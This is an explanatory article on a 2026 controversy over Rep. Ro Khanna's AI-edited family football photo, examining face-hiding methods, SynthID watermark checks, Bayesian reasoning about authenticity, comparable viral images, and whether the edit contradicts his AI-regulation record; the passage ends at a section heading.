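Khanna's reason for editing the picture is plausible. People in framed family photos haven't agreed to appear in a congressman's post, and some of them may be children. Anyone who saw the unedited picture could have saved it, enlarged the shelf and searched for the faces with facial recognition software.

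Whether AI was a good way to protect those people is a separate question. A blur, an AI distortion and a solid box all hide a face from a casual viewer, but they leave different amounts of information about it in the image.

Blurring hides a person's identity less well than it appears to. Averaging destroys information because many different sets of pixels have the same average. Four pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 average 25, and so do four pixels that are all 25, so nobody can recover the original with certainty. But someone trying to identify the face doesn't need to reconstruct it. They can blur clear photos of the likely people in the same way and see which one matches best. A candidate whose pixels average 90 where the blurred photo has 25 is a poor match.

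This kind of matching works only if the right person is among the candidates. A stranger who didn't know who was pictured on Khanna's shelf would find it much harder. But a politician's relatives make a short list of candidates, and photos of some may already be public. A very heavy blur would make matching harder, because it leaves only a few broad patches of color to compare.

The protection from an AI distortion is harder to predict than that from a blur, where an expert can calculate what remains of the original. The result of an AI edit depends on the request, the model and the random noise at the start, so the user has to inspect every face to see whether it worked. If the model replaces a face with an unrelated one, no facial features are left to match. But the model uses the original photo as a reference, and it may carry over hair, clothing, skin color or the way people are standing.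 A relative might recognize a wedding photo from the arrangement of the people alone.

An invented face could also happen to resemble a real person, which poses a small risk to that person. This hardly matters for the faces on Khanna's shelf, which are too warped to pass for portraits, but it could matter with a model that generates more convincing faces.

A solid box is the safest of the three. The program sets every pixel inside it to the same value, such as 255 for white, replacing what was there. Two different faces produce the same result, so even perfect recognition software can't tell them apart. The box has to be fully opaque and cover the whole photo, and the user has to share a flattened copy, because some file formats keep the original in a separate layer underneath.

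### Sending the photos to OpenAI

Users normally have to upload the original photo to an AI service to have it hide a face. If Khanna used ChatGPT or a similar online service, he uploaded a clear picture of the relatives he was trying to protect. A blur brush or a box can cover a face on the phone itself, without uploading the photo.

In 2025, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, including uploaded files, unless the user opted out. It did not train on data from business customers or developers by default. It normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. OpenAI may have changed these terms since, and Khanna hasn't described his account or settings, so there is no way to tell from his replies whether the family photos could end up in training data.

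Apart from any use in training, a company that stores a picture can lose it in a breach or have to hand it over to a court. These risks are probably small for one photo of a living room, and many people already keep their family pictures with Google or Apple on similar terms. Still, the relatives had no more say in uploading the photo than they would have had in posting it.

Khanna's explanation could still be true. In his second reply he said he wanted to protect privacy "on social media", and the edit did keep the faces from people on X. Giving a picture to one company is very different from publishing it to millions of people. He can still be criticized for exposing his relatives to an additional party when he didn't need to.

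### What the edit can and can't explain

Khanna's account explains the warped faces, because he asked the software to hide them. It can also explain the missing photo. A model told to make a picture unrecognizable might remove it, and one that redraws a crowded shelf might leave something out.

Khanna said nothing about editing the television, but whole-frame regeneration would have redrawn it too, so the errors there are unsurprising. The screen probably showed Fox's "BIG NOON" logo originally. If so, the version in the posted picture has the right number of letters in both words, and four of the seven are correct and in the right place, as you would expect from a slightly bad copy. The football players who seemed to melt into the end zone were tiny figures on a small screen, so they would have been difficult for the model to redraw.

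These errors do little to show whether a real photograph existed, because garbled text is likely in both AI-edited photos and entirely AI-generated pictures. A model that generated the whole scene might also have produced a faulty Fox logo, since its training data would have included plenty of football broadcasts. But critics were wrong to treat the television as a contradiction of Khanna's story, because someone who asked only for a blur could easily have got a strange television.

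Editing could in principle have added or duplicated the vents, but Khanna said that the wall really looks that way. Readers can check his claim against the second picture.

Khanna's explanation is therefore a believable account of what he wanted, but it leaves out that the software redrew parts of the photo. He may not have known this, because someone who asks a chatbot to blur a photo can reasonably expect it to do only that, and nothing in the finished picture marks the redrawn areas.

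A simpler tool would have been enough to hide the frames on the shelf. Most phones let people draw on a photo or crop it, and free programs can blur a selected area without changing the rest. *PrismGPT* (2026), a study of photo retouching, attributes the poor results of generative editors to "identity-altering artifacts from pixel regeneration" and compares these editors with systems in which an AI model plans the adjustments and ordinary photo software carries them out. A chatbot that worked this way could have edited the photo more safely by finding the frames and running a normal blur on those areas alone.

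The main argument for a generative edit is appearance. White boxes look clumsy in a warm picture of a father and son, and they make people wonder what is underneath. A good AI edit could have left a natural-looking shelf that nobody thought about. But with a box or a blur, viewers can see that someone has hidden something on purpose. They couldn't see that from the warped faces, and people took them for mistakes in a fake photo.

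## The second picture, Jake Tapper's check and similar cases

The second picture shows the same living room with plain white boxes over the family photos. Khanna attached it to his 9:34 a.m. reply on Sunday 29 November and called it "the original picture with just those photos blocked out". If that is right, everything outside the boxes is unedited.

Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), a fact check from 1 December, prints the two pictures one above the other. They differ most at the shelf, where boxes in the second picture cover the faces that were warped in the posted one. The second picture also makes it easier to notice that a third family photo is missing from the posted one, as Novak found. That change was easy to overlook because a missing frame, unlike a melted face, doesn't look like a mistake.

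The vents also appear in the second picture. If that picture is genuine, they are part of the house, as Khanna said, and the critics were wrong about them.

Raw Story's *Dem 2028 hopeful slapped with brutal online pile-on* (2026) lists two more complaints about the posted picture: a stair rail that bends at a strange angle, and football players on the television who seem to be missing limbs. The missing limbs and the illegible network logo look like copying errors, so an unedited photo should show whole players and a legible logo. The rail could also be an error, or it could be an odd feature of the house, like the vents. Neither Lead Stories nor Novak examines these details.

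### What the detectors found

Lead Stories ran both pictures through OpenAI's verification tool. The tool found a SynthID watermark in the posted picture, so that was the provenance signal that had survived on X. It found no SynthID watermark in the second picture. Lead Stories also ran the second picture through Hive's detector, which looks for signs of AI generation in general rather than one company's watermark. The result was "not likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content". Novak also reports that AI image detectors did not flag the second picture.

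Lead Stories takes the missing watermark to indicate that OpenAI's image tools had not processed the second picture. A negative result can't establish that by itself, but the first picture is a useful control, because Khanna put both on X and the first kept its watermark. Ordinary editing doesn't necessarily remove SynthID either. Novak reports that it was still present in other pictures after someone had run them through Adobe Photoshop. So if OpenAI's software had produced the room in the second picture, uploading it and drawing a few boxes would probably not have removed the watermark.

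An AI-generated picture could have passed the watermark checks if it came from a company that uses neither OpenAI's nor Google's watermark. Hive's result is some evidence against that, though detectors like Hive's make more mistakes than watermark checks do.

### Tapper's check

CNN anchor Jake Tapper asked Khanna for the unedited photo. In a post on X that Raw Story quotes, Tapper wrote that Khanna had sent him the version from "before he used AI to remove the kids' photos", and added, "And it checks out." He attached a screenshot from OpenAI's verification tool that read "No OpenAI signals detected". Mullick writes that the photo appeared authentic.

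Raw Story published its article at 9:45 a.m. on Sunday, eleven minutes after Khanna posted the second picture. Tapper probably had the photo before the public saw the version with boxes. He also seems to have received a different file, with the family photos uncovered.

Khanna had written "blur" both times, but Tapper wrote "remove". If Khanna had asked the software to remove some photos, he would have wanted the missing one to disappear, and the warped faces would be the errors. Tapper may have been paraphrasing loosely. He also mentioned "kids", which makes the privacy reason a little more concrete than Khanna had made it.

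Tapper's check was quick, and he reported the result of one tool. The tool's page warns that content without a signal "may still have been AI-generated" by other means. A photo file straight from a phone usually records the time and the device, but neither Tapper nor Lead Stories reports any such data. They also don't mention a forensic specialist of the kind PolitiFact consulted about the McConnell photo.

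Anyone with the unedited photo and a recording of Fox's broadcast could also search the recording for the play shown on the television. A match would show that someone took the photo during the game or a replay of it, since an image model would be very unlikely to produce one by accident. No such comparison appears in the coverage up to 1 December.

None of that coverage reports that Khanna released the original file. He had a reason to keep it private, since it shows the faces he was trying to hide, but he could have let a forensic laboratory examine it in confidence.

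### How far each finding should move a reader

By Sunday morning everyone agreed that AI had been used on the posted picture. Two explanations were left: Khanna had edited a real photograph, or he had invented the scene. A reader can weigh evidence between them with Bayes' rule, which in this form is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if the scene was real / chance of the finding if it was invented)

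Even odds (1 to 1) mean a 50% chance that the scene was real. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the reasoning, and nobody has measured them.

An OpenAI watermark is about as likely on an edited photograph as on an invented scene, because the software marks the whole output either way. If the tool finds the watermark 95% of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and a reader who gave each explanation a 50% chance stays at 50%.

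Tapper's check showed that Khanna produced a matching photo when a journalist asked for one, and that OpenAI's tool found no signal in it. If the scene was real, Khanna would very likely have the photo on his phone, so we assume a 90% chance that he could and would send it. If he had invented the scene, he would have needed a second convincing fake, free of distortions, and the nerve to send it to a CNN anchor. We assume a 20% chance of that, which is generous to the skeptics.

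A real photograph would almost never contain a watermark signal. A fake might also lack one, because it came from another company's model or because someone stripped the watermark, so we can assume that half of such fakes would contain no signal. The chance of both findings together is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the scene was real and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it was invented.

| Finding | Chance if real | Chance if invented | Ratio | From 50% to |
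|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the posted picture | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| No OpenAI signal in the photo sent to Tapper | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| Khanna supplies a matching photo | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Both parts of Tapper's check | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |

Khanna having a photo to send is stronger evidence than the "No OpenAI signals detected" message, which looked like the proof in Tapper's screenshot.

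The second picture does not justify multiplying the odds by nine again, because it presumably comes from the same original. If Khanna had faked one clean photo, the copy with boxes would be clean as well. Hive's result adds evidence because its method is different. If Hive clears 90% of real photos and 45% of good fakes, its result doubles the odds that the photo is real from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

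The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thought on Sunday morning that there was a 20% chance the scene was real should end up at 69% after Tapper's check, while someone who started at 5% should end up at 32%.

The watermark was also stronger evidence of invention on Saturday night, when a viewer might have supposed that the picture was an ordinary, unedited photo. Suppose a viewer gave even odds to a real scene but thought that only one real photo in five had been through OpenAI's software. The chance of a watermark would then be 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 if the scene was real, one fifth of the 0.95 chance if it was invented. Seeing the watermark would lower the viewer's probability of a real scene from 50% to 17%. People who grew suspicious when they saw the flag were therefore reasoning sensibly, unless they treated it as conclusive. If half of all real photos had been through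 the software, the probability would fall only to 33%, so the watermark becomes weaker evidence of invention as more people use chatbots for retouching.

### When a missing signal misleads

An earlier viral picture shows why the missing signal should get only a modest ratio. *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem* (Novak, 2026), published in September, covered an image that appeared to show the president kissing his assistant on a golf course. Google's Gemini found no SynthID watermark in it but said the image might still be AI-generated. Anthropic's Claude leaned towards a real photo, citing natural-looking background blur, consistent lighting and correct hands. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave similar answers. Gizmodo nevertheless captioned it as an AI image.

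Repeated checks of one picture can also disagree. The Intercept (2026) reported in January that the White House had used an altered photo of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights activist in Minnesota. Google's system at first flagged the picture as manipulated with Google's AI tools, but later tests gave different responses, which raised questions about how consistent SynthID checks are. An original photo existed for comparison, so the finding that the picture was altered didn't depend on the watermark.

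### Olivia Reingold's election-night picture

Three and a half weeks before Khanna's post, a journalist had got into similar trouble. Olivia Reingold is a staff writer at The Free Press, the publication led by Bari Weiss, who also heads CBS News. On 3 November 2026 she was at the election-night party of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race that night. She posted a picture on X and listed the luxury goods she had spotted, among them Rolex watches, a Moncler jacket, Valentino heels and a Chanel bag. As Novak explains, the implication was that supporters of a working-class party shouldn't dress like that. (One line of his article dates the post to 3 October. The number in the post's address puts it just before 9 p.m. Eastern on 3 November.)

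Julia Black, a reporter at Vanity Fair, thought the picture looked wrong. A colleague pointed out that the bag didn't match others Chanel had sold, and that the shoes were oddly proportioned and had several punched holes in the straps that the real Valentino style lacks. Black ran the picture through a detector, which identified it as made with AI tools. Gizmodo repeated the test on SynthID.com and found the watermark.

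Reingold replied on Thursday 5 November, a little over two hours after Black posted the colleague's objections. She wrote that she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" the image, that the woman was real, and that the image still showed her in Valentino shoes with a Chanel bag.

Defector's *Free Press Dumbass Has An AI Whoopsie* (2026) appeared within an hour and a half of her reply and connected the picture to what it called The Free Press's project of dehumanizing Arabs. Raw Story's *'Most loyal' Bari Weiss soldier humiliated as AI-altered El-Sayed smear goes viral* (2026) and Landymore's *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters* (2026) both called the picture a smear. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* objected more specifically that she had posted an AI-sharpened picture as though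 it were objective reality.

That objection is a good one, because a generative model has to add plausible detail of its own to sharpen a dim or blurry photo. Shoe straps and the clasp of a bag are small, like the faces on Khanna's shelf, and a viewer would use them to recognize the brand. The edit may therefore have altered the details that Reingold's post was about.

Her account could still be true. She says she saw these things in the room, and a model could have added the extra holes to a genuine pair of shoes. The shoes could also have been imitations that really had extra holes, which would make her claim about designer goods wrong. An unedited photo would help show which explanation is right, but Novak does not report that anyone independent has checked one. Gizmodo asked Reingold for comment and was directed to her posts on X.

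### The Trump pictures

New pictures of Trump apparently kissing Harp circulated over the same holiday weekend as Khanna's post. One copy went up on X on Thanksgiving afternoon, 26 November, and others spread on Threads and Instagram. ZeroGPT rated these pictures real despite their OpenAI watermark, and so did another site, imagedetector.com, with a "high" confidence score.

Novak concluded on 1 December that they were "almost certainly fake". He had just dealt with Khanna's photo. He wrote that the watermark could not settle the question and relied on other evidence.

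He compared the woman with a photograph of Harp taken in the Oval Office in February and found that they were plainly different people. He suggests that a model might well get Harp wrong because she had received little public attention until a few months earlier. By itself, the comparison shows only that the woman isn't Harp, not whether Trump kissed somebody else. Novak also notes that Harp isn't known to golf with the president.

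Several versions were circulating, some pixelated and some sharper, and Novak couldn't tell which came first. In the sharper ones, the words on Trump's hat are garbled. This is about as weak as the garbled logo on Khanna's television as evidence that the picture was AI-generated, since someone could have garbled the words by sharpening an older picture with AI.

No reliable outlet had anything to support the pictures, which is much stronger evidence. A president is surrounded by staff, security and reporters, so a real kiss on a golf course would probably have left some other trace. Nobody should have expected independent reports of Khanna's quiet afternoon at home with his father, because such an afternoon leaves hardly any trace.

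The watermark result was positive in all three cases, but the other evidence differed. Khanna vouched for his photo, published a version without AI editing and gave an unedited one to a journalist. Reingold also stood by her picture, but the distortions affected the point in dispute and no outsider reported checking the original. Nobody credible vouched for the Trump pictures. On this evidence, Khanna's scene is very probably real and the kiss very probably invented. Reingold's woman in designer shoes is likely real, but the details of the picture are doubtful.

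### Who remained unconvinced

Khanna's explanation and the second picture didn't end the argument. Novak wrote on 1 December that many people still didn't believe the photo was real, though he gave no number. Political Wire said on Monday that Khanna's admission had fueled doubts about the image. That is understandable, because he had confirmed to skeptics that AI was involved, and the note underneath still described the picture as AI-generated.

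Some critics had doubts about staging, which an unedited original could not resolve. Joe Concha, a Fox News contributor quoted by Raw Story, asked why anyone would sit at an angle to the television when another sofa faced it. He pointed out that Michigan is a swing state and accused Khanna of pandering. People can pose for an unedited photo, and no detector can tell whether Khanna sat down to watch the game or to have his picture taken.

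Vickie Paladino, a Republican on the New York City Council, speculated instead that a real photo from the family's "actual lavish homes" would have damaged Khanna's image as a champion of the working class. The second picture is reasonable evidence against that, since it shows the same modest room without any sign of AI.

Others found it funny. Raw Story reports that Khanna's first reply set off more jokes, including one from the Democratic strategist Mike Gehrke, who said candidates should have to denounce Khanna's bad AI images to qualify for the party's debates. The joke doesn't depend on whether the scene was real or invented.

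Trust in Tapper also mattered. Smith presented him as coming to Khanna's defense, and Legal Insurrection tagged the article "media bias". A reader who believes Tapper would vouch for a Democrat's photo whatever it showed should give his statement little weight, which would move the ratio of nine in the calculation above towards one. Anybody can check the second picture without relying on Tapper by uploading it to the same public tools.

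Khanna's reply with the second picture is his last statement about the photo in the coverage up to 1 December. Newsweek had emailed his office for comment, and Marsden reports no answer. Neither Lead Stories nor Novak quotes OpenAI or X about the note.

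## Whether the edit contradicts what Khanna says about AI

Some critics accepted that Khanna had started from a real photo but still objected because he had spent more than a year warning people about AI. But his warnings are mostly about what AI companies and governments do, and they don't rule out using a chatbot to hide faces in a photo. His carelessness with the result is harder to defend.

### Khanna's record on AI

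At an Axios summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, Khanna complained that "we have no regulation", asked why tech companies should have "carte blanche" and called for basic safety rules. He also said he was optimistic that AI could help with disease, education and production, but that it must not deepen the country's economic divides. He compared AI to electricity, which also needed safeguards, and regretted that nobody had asked him about AI and jobs during the 2024 campaign.

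By August 2026, Khanna wanted a response to AI on the scale of the New Deal, the economic programs of the 1930s. Bolt (2026) covered the idea in *Ro Khanna Says the Threat of AI Demands ‘America’s Next New Deal’* for Townhall, a conservative site that favors free markets.

On 20 September Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, appeared on CBS's *Face the Nation*. He had written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies. According to the host, Margaret Brennan, the letters urged them to follow American firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic in slowing AI development until society had guardrails. None had replied. "Winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war," Khanna said (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He named two dangers, loss of control and misuse, and said the Chinese firms had done nothing about either. Mullick writes that Khanna's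 concerns about misuse centered on cybersecurity and public safety.

Eight days later, CNBC reported that Khanna was planning a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes its main provisions from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, meaning each version helps build a more capable one, and models that change their own goals or shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

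The agency would license the training and deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors inside the companies would report to it. Employees who disabled a safeguard or a kill switch would face criminal penalties. AI companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna told CNBC that he wanted to "give voice to the AI safety community", and said he had drawn on talks with nonprofits in that field rather than requests from AI executives.

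Mullick also reports that Khanna has proposed an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Mullick doesn't date the proposal, but the licensing agency in the planned bill would work similarly.

Khanna's other main theme is who controls the technology. On 1 October, Bolt (2026) disputed his argument in *Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires*, replying that President Trump's AI accord doesn't depend on trusting tech billionaires. In a later X post, quoted by Hartley, Khanna warned against surrendering "our autonomy to govern ourselves to AI systems or tech billionaires". The number in the post's address suggests that he posted it shortly after 11 p.m. Eastern on Wednesday 25 November, about two and a half days before he posted the football picture.

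### The charge of hypocrisy

Several people made parts of this charge, but nobody quoted in the coverage made all of it. Smith said that the congressman for Silicon Valley had warned Americans about AI's dangers three days before. Smith was probably referring to Khanna's post of 25 November. Hartley quoted that post directly after Khanna's explanation of the photo, and introduced it by saying that Khanna had "previously criticized the use of AI". Mullick mentioned the photo alongside the FDA proposal and the remark about nuclear war.

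Hartley's article, tagged "Slop Secret", also treated the edit as something Khanna had hidden until he "came clean". The X user who joked about a "totally normal guy" suggested that Khanna was pretending to be ordinary. The Gateway Pundit article that VoteWiser reposted made a related point by mentioning the "wholesome family moment" alongside his presidential ambitions. It quoted him as saying that he was "certainly considering" a run and was traveling to see "whether the message will resonate".

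Together these points make a serious case. Khanna has told the public that AI threatens self-government and perhaps civilization. He then gave a family photo to a commercial AI service for a trivial edit, posted the result as a glimpse of his private life while considering a run for president, and mentioned the AI only after strangers had found it. A critic could add that Khanna wants independent auditors inside AI companies, presumably because he doesn't think the public should have to take the companies' word. Yet his own followers learned about the edit from a detection tool. If he wasn't open about AI when so little was at stake, people might reasonably wonder how open he would be about something important.

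### Whether he broke a rule of his own

To show that Khanna is a hypocrite in the usual sense, a critic needs to name a standard that Khanna holds other people to but doesn't keep himself.

The edit doesn't contradict the planned bill. The bill would require AI companies to have licenses, audits and insurance, and would set criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards and people who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. None of this applies to someone who asks ChatGPT to blur a picture. The letters to Chinese firms were requests to slow the development of AI, which is compatible with using existing models. In the post of 25 November, Khanna objected to letting machines or rich men govern, which is unrelated to retouching a bookshelf in a photo.

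Hartley's phrase "criticized the use of AI" is therefore broader than the sentence it introduces. Khanna had criticized a particular use, or more exactly a transfer of political power, and he had praised other uses in 2025.

His comparison with the FDA makes this clearer. People who want the government to test medicines still take medicines, and testing is needed because people will take them. Similarly, a licensing system for AI models assumes that companies will release some of them and that the public will use them. Khanna's comparison with electricity implies the same, since people who support wiring codes still use electricity.

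Khanna's use of an AI image editor is very weak evidence about whether he sincerely believes his warnings about AI. The dangers he describes come from much more capable systems escaping human control, or from people using AI for attacks, and blurring a photo doesn't expose him to either. Someone who sincerely believed in those dangers would be about as likely to retouch a photo with a chatbot as someone who didn't. A critic can reply that no agency has approved the editor, and that Khanna, who says AI has too little regulation, resembles someone who warns about untested drugs and then takes one. That would be a good objection if he had said that image editors were dangerous to their users. Taking the drug casts doubt on the warning because the drug could hurt the person who takes it.

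His complaint about concentrated power is a little harder to reconcile with the edit. OpenAI is one of the companies he wants to restrain, and if he used ChatGPT, he gave the company a picture of his home and relatives, and perhaps a subscription fee. But one more edit adds practically nothing to OpenAI's power, and as a member of Congress he can do far more about that power by writing laws than by giving up a chatbot. The charge of inconsistency would be much stronger if he had asked other people to boycott the company, but none of the statements described above does that.

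The AI Ads Act, a bill against deceptive AI in elections, is the closest thing in Khanna's record to a rule about pictures. He introduced it with Senator Adam Schiff, according to a July release from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Whether the bill is relevant to a family photo depends on labeling, and Khanna's warnings about extinction or billionaires don't help settle that.

The charge of inconsistency is therefore weak for the policies that critics cited, though they were right that the timing was awkward. Many people probably know little more about Khanna's position than that he "warns about AI", and a reader who knew only that would naturally be surprised to find him using it.

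### Whether he staged an ordinary afternoon

The complaint about staging was damaging while people thought the scene was invented, but that version of it no longer held once the evidence pointed strongly to a real photo.

The AI edit also did not make Khanna look more ordinary, since the second picture shows the same room and the same two men. If anything, clear family portraits would have made the scene homier. A politician who used AI to replace an expensive sofa with a cheap one would deserve the accusation, because the edit would change what the picture suggests about him, but there is no sign of such a change here.

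The remaining suspicion is that Khanna posted the picture for political benefit, and he may well have. He was openly considering a campaign, and a son watching football with his father makes an appealing subject. He could also have wanted to share a nice afternoon. But this suspicion, like Joe Concha's complaint about pandering, has nothing to do with AI and would apply to most family pictures that politicians publish.

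Critics have a stronger case when they object that he didn't disclose the edit. The caption presented the picture as a snapshot, and viewers had no reason to think that software had redrawn the room. They could have been misled about details such as how many framed photos stood on the shelf. Those details are trivial, and what most people would have understood from the post, that he was watching the game with his father, was very probably true. He also admitted using AI in his first reply, the morning after the post. "Secret" is a fair word for what he left out of the caption, but it suggests that he tried harder to hide the edit than anyone has shown.

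### Carelessness

Novak's complaint avoids the weaknesses of the others. He accepts that the photo was real and doesn't accuse Khanna of betraying his principles. He says the trouble "could have been easily avoided" and that elected representatives "should know better". Once a picture has an AI watermark, he writes, it is "incredibly hard to convince people your image is real".

How much Khanna should have known is debatable. OpenAI's use of SynthID and Google's public checking site were both only months old, and many well-informed people would not have expected a blurred bookshelf to make a whole photo test positive. But Olivia Reingold's picture had caused a very similar argument three weeks earlier, and Khanna follows AI more closely than most members of Congress.

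Khanna didn't need technical knowledge to see the warped faces, and he would probably have noticed them if he had looked at the picture properly before posting it. His first reply understated how many family photos had changed, so he may still not have looked closely by Sunday morning. Even if someone else made the edit, the picture went out on his account.

The mistake is also awkward given the title of his bill. Khanna wants standards for human control over AI, which at minimum means that someone checks what a system has done before it has consequences. In this case the system did more than he says he asked for, and apparently nobody checked. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the bill concerns systems that might escape a laboratory, and the photo only embarrassed him. Still, this criticism is more relevant to his views than the charge that he used AI at all.

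His supporters could cite the same facts as a small example of why AI products need oversight, since the product changed a user's photo in ways he hadn't requested and didn't point out the changes. Khanna didn't make that argument in either of his replies. It would have been a decent answer, although it might have sounded like an excuse because he had skipped the simplest check.

This has little bearing on whether his policies are good, since a legislator can be right about licensing AI companies and still be clumsy with a photo. But it does give voters a reason to expect more care from his office, particularly because he represents Silicon Valley and wants a leading part in writing the rules for AI.

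### Trump's AI image of Khanna

In May 2026, six months before the family photo, President Trump posted an AI-generated picture on his social network, Truth Social, to attack Khanna, and demanded that Fox News stop putting him on air. Mediaite's *Trump Launches Vicious AI Attack Demanding Fox News Ban Popular Dem* called the attack "disturbing".

The post appeared the weekend the president's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., was getting married in the Bahamas. The president had said he would miss the wedding because of government business and his love for the country. On Saturday 23 May, Khanna congratulated the younger Trump on X and added, "Sorry for distracting your Dad with this important work." NDTV (2026) reproduced the message, which had a picture attached.

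Khanna's reply doesn't mention AI. It mocks Trump for claiming to be too busy for his son's wedding and then finding time to attack a congressman online, and that joke doesn't depend on how the picture was made. The Daily Beast, however, described the reply as a dig at the president's use of AI. If it was, a critic could say that Khanna mocked Trump for something Khanna later did himself.

The two men also used AI for different purposes. Trump's picture was fabricated to attack an opponent, and it accompanied a demand that a television network exclude that opponent. Khanna's picture started as a photograph of his living room, and he says he altered it to protect relatives. A president pressing a broadcaster to drop a critic is much more serious than making either kind of picture, and it doesn't require AI.

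Khanna's picture was far less hostile than Trump's, but it was worse in one respect, because it gave viewers less warning that AI was involved. An openly fabricated attack picture is unlikely to mislead many people about what happened, because they can see it is fake. An edited snapshot looks like a record of a real room, so viewers trust details that the software may have made up.

Khanna's critics accused him of falling short of his own standards. He could do that however badly Trump behaved, so pointing to Trump doesn't settle whether Khanna was hypocritical.

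### Evidence of political effect

The coverage by Political Wire, Hartley, Mullick, Marsden and Novak includes no polling on the photo or any other measure of its effect on Khanna's prospects. Political Wire called him a "potential presidential candidate" and linked to what it considered the best joke about the picture. The post drew jokes and nearly two million views, but people can laugh at a politician without changing their minds about supporting him.

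An ordinary poll would probably miss a small effect anyway. Suppose that 5% of Democratic voters favored Khanna before the photo, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that pollsters questioned 500 of them before it and another 500 afterwards. The standard error of the difference between the two results is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500)

where p₁ and p₂ are his shares of support in the two polls. If his support fell from 5% to 2.5%, this comes to about 1.2 percentage points. Statisticians usually want a difference of about twice the standard error, here 2.4 points, before they rule out chance. Khanna would therefore have to lose about half his support before two such polls could clearly show it. Even then, the polls couldn't separate the photo from everything else that happened between them.

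Researchers could learn more from a survey experiment. They could randomly assign voters to see the posted picture with the Community Note, the second picture, or the posted picture with Khanna's explanation, and then ask what they think of him. The third group's answers would help to show whether the explanation repaired any damage.

Within a week of the episode, Khanna told a shadow hearing, an unofficial session that lawmakers hold without a committee's formal powers, that Congress must regulate and tax AI to protect jobs and limit inequality. Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*, a story from the news agency IANS dated 4 December, quotes him on the competition with China: "whether we win or we lose, those risks could not be greater."

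## Whether an AI-edited photo should be labelled

Khanna probably broke no rule by posting the picture without saying he had used AI. His own bill on AI in elections doesn't require labels, the House's ethics guidance applies only when there is intent to mislead, and X requires disclosure only from a narrow group of users. He should still have mentioned the edit, because it would have taken one sentence and he couldn't vouch for everything the software had redrawn.

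### The AI Ads Act

The bill Khanna introduced with Senator Schiff may show what standard he would apply to other people. The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) would amend a section of the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 on fraudulent claims to speak for a campaign. Current law bars candidates and people who work for them from pretending to speak for a rival candidate or party on a matter that damages the rival. A separate clause bars anyone from raising money by pretending to act for a candidate or party.

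The bill would extend the first ban to everyone, whether or not the false message damaged anybody. Both bans would also cover people who claim to speak for other political organizations, including made-up ones, and would explicitly include fraud that uses content "generated in whole or in part" with generative AI.

The bill doesn't define any of these terms. "In part" is broad enough to include an AI-edited photo, but the bill covers such a photo only when someone uses it to misrepresent whom they speak for. It doesn't require anyone to label or disclose anything.

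Despite its name, the bill doesn't mention payment either, so an unpaid post on a personal account could violate it. A stranger who posted an AI-generated video of Khanna asking for donations and passed it off as a message from his campaign would clearly violate it. But Khanna posted a picture of himself under his own name, so the bill wouldn't apply to him, even if he had fabricated the whole scene.

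Khanna has described the bill more broadly in *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), a release from Schiff's office, saying it would "ban AI-generated content that deceives the public about candidates or elections". An invented football afternoon, posted by a likely presidential candidate, would arguably fit that description, so the case against an invented scene would be stronger under the release's wording than under the bill's.

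The bill isn't law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Schiff introduced the Senate version, S. 5135, on 27 July 2026, and the House version, H.R. 9985, followed on 30 July. The bill's supporters include Common Cause and Public Citizen. Craig Holman of Public Citizen says about 30 states have passed laws against such deception in their own elections.

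### The House's own rules

In January 2020 the House Ethics Committee sent members a two-page memo, *Intentional Use of Audio-Visual Distortions & Deep Fakes*. The committee warned that members who post deep fakes "or other audio-visual distortions intended to mislead the public" may violate the House's code of conduct. It defined deep fakes as realistic forgeries generated with AI. The memo covers social media in general and contains no request for labels.

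Hiding a relative's face is an intentional distortion, but it is meant to withhold a detail, not to mislead people about what happened. If Khanna's account is true, he didn't intend to mislead anyone, and the evidence that the scene was real supports him. The damage to the television was presumably an accident. The committee treats accidents, such as sharing the wrong video, as embarrassing but much less serious.

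Under the memo, members and their staff should also make "reasonable efforts" to consider whether a picture is a deep fake or a deliberate distortion before they share it. Khanna knew where his picture came from, so he probably met that standard. Still, anyone looking at the picture with that question in mind would have seen the faces on the shelf. Members are also responsible for what their staff do, so Khanna's responsibility is the same whether or not the "we" in his first reply included an aide.

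KSL's *Ethics panel warns House members not to share fake images* reported that the warning was the committee's first about fake images on social media and might be difficult to enforce. A rule about intent is hard to enforce because a member can usually offer an innocent explanation.

*The House of Representatives Communications Standards Manual* (2024), from the House Communications Standards Commission, is stricter but covers only official communications, which members may not use for "visual misrepresentations of other individuals", including deep fakes. The faces on Khanna's shelf no longer look like anyone in particular, so it would be hard to argue that the picture misrepresents them.

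However, the manual also bans family photos that have nothing to do with official business. Khanna posted the picture from @RoKhanna. If that were an official account, the manual would have banned the photo even with a label. The manual doesn't apply to a politician's personal or campaign account.

### X's labels

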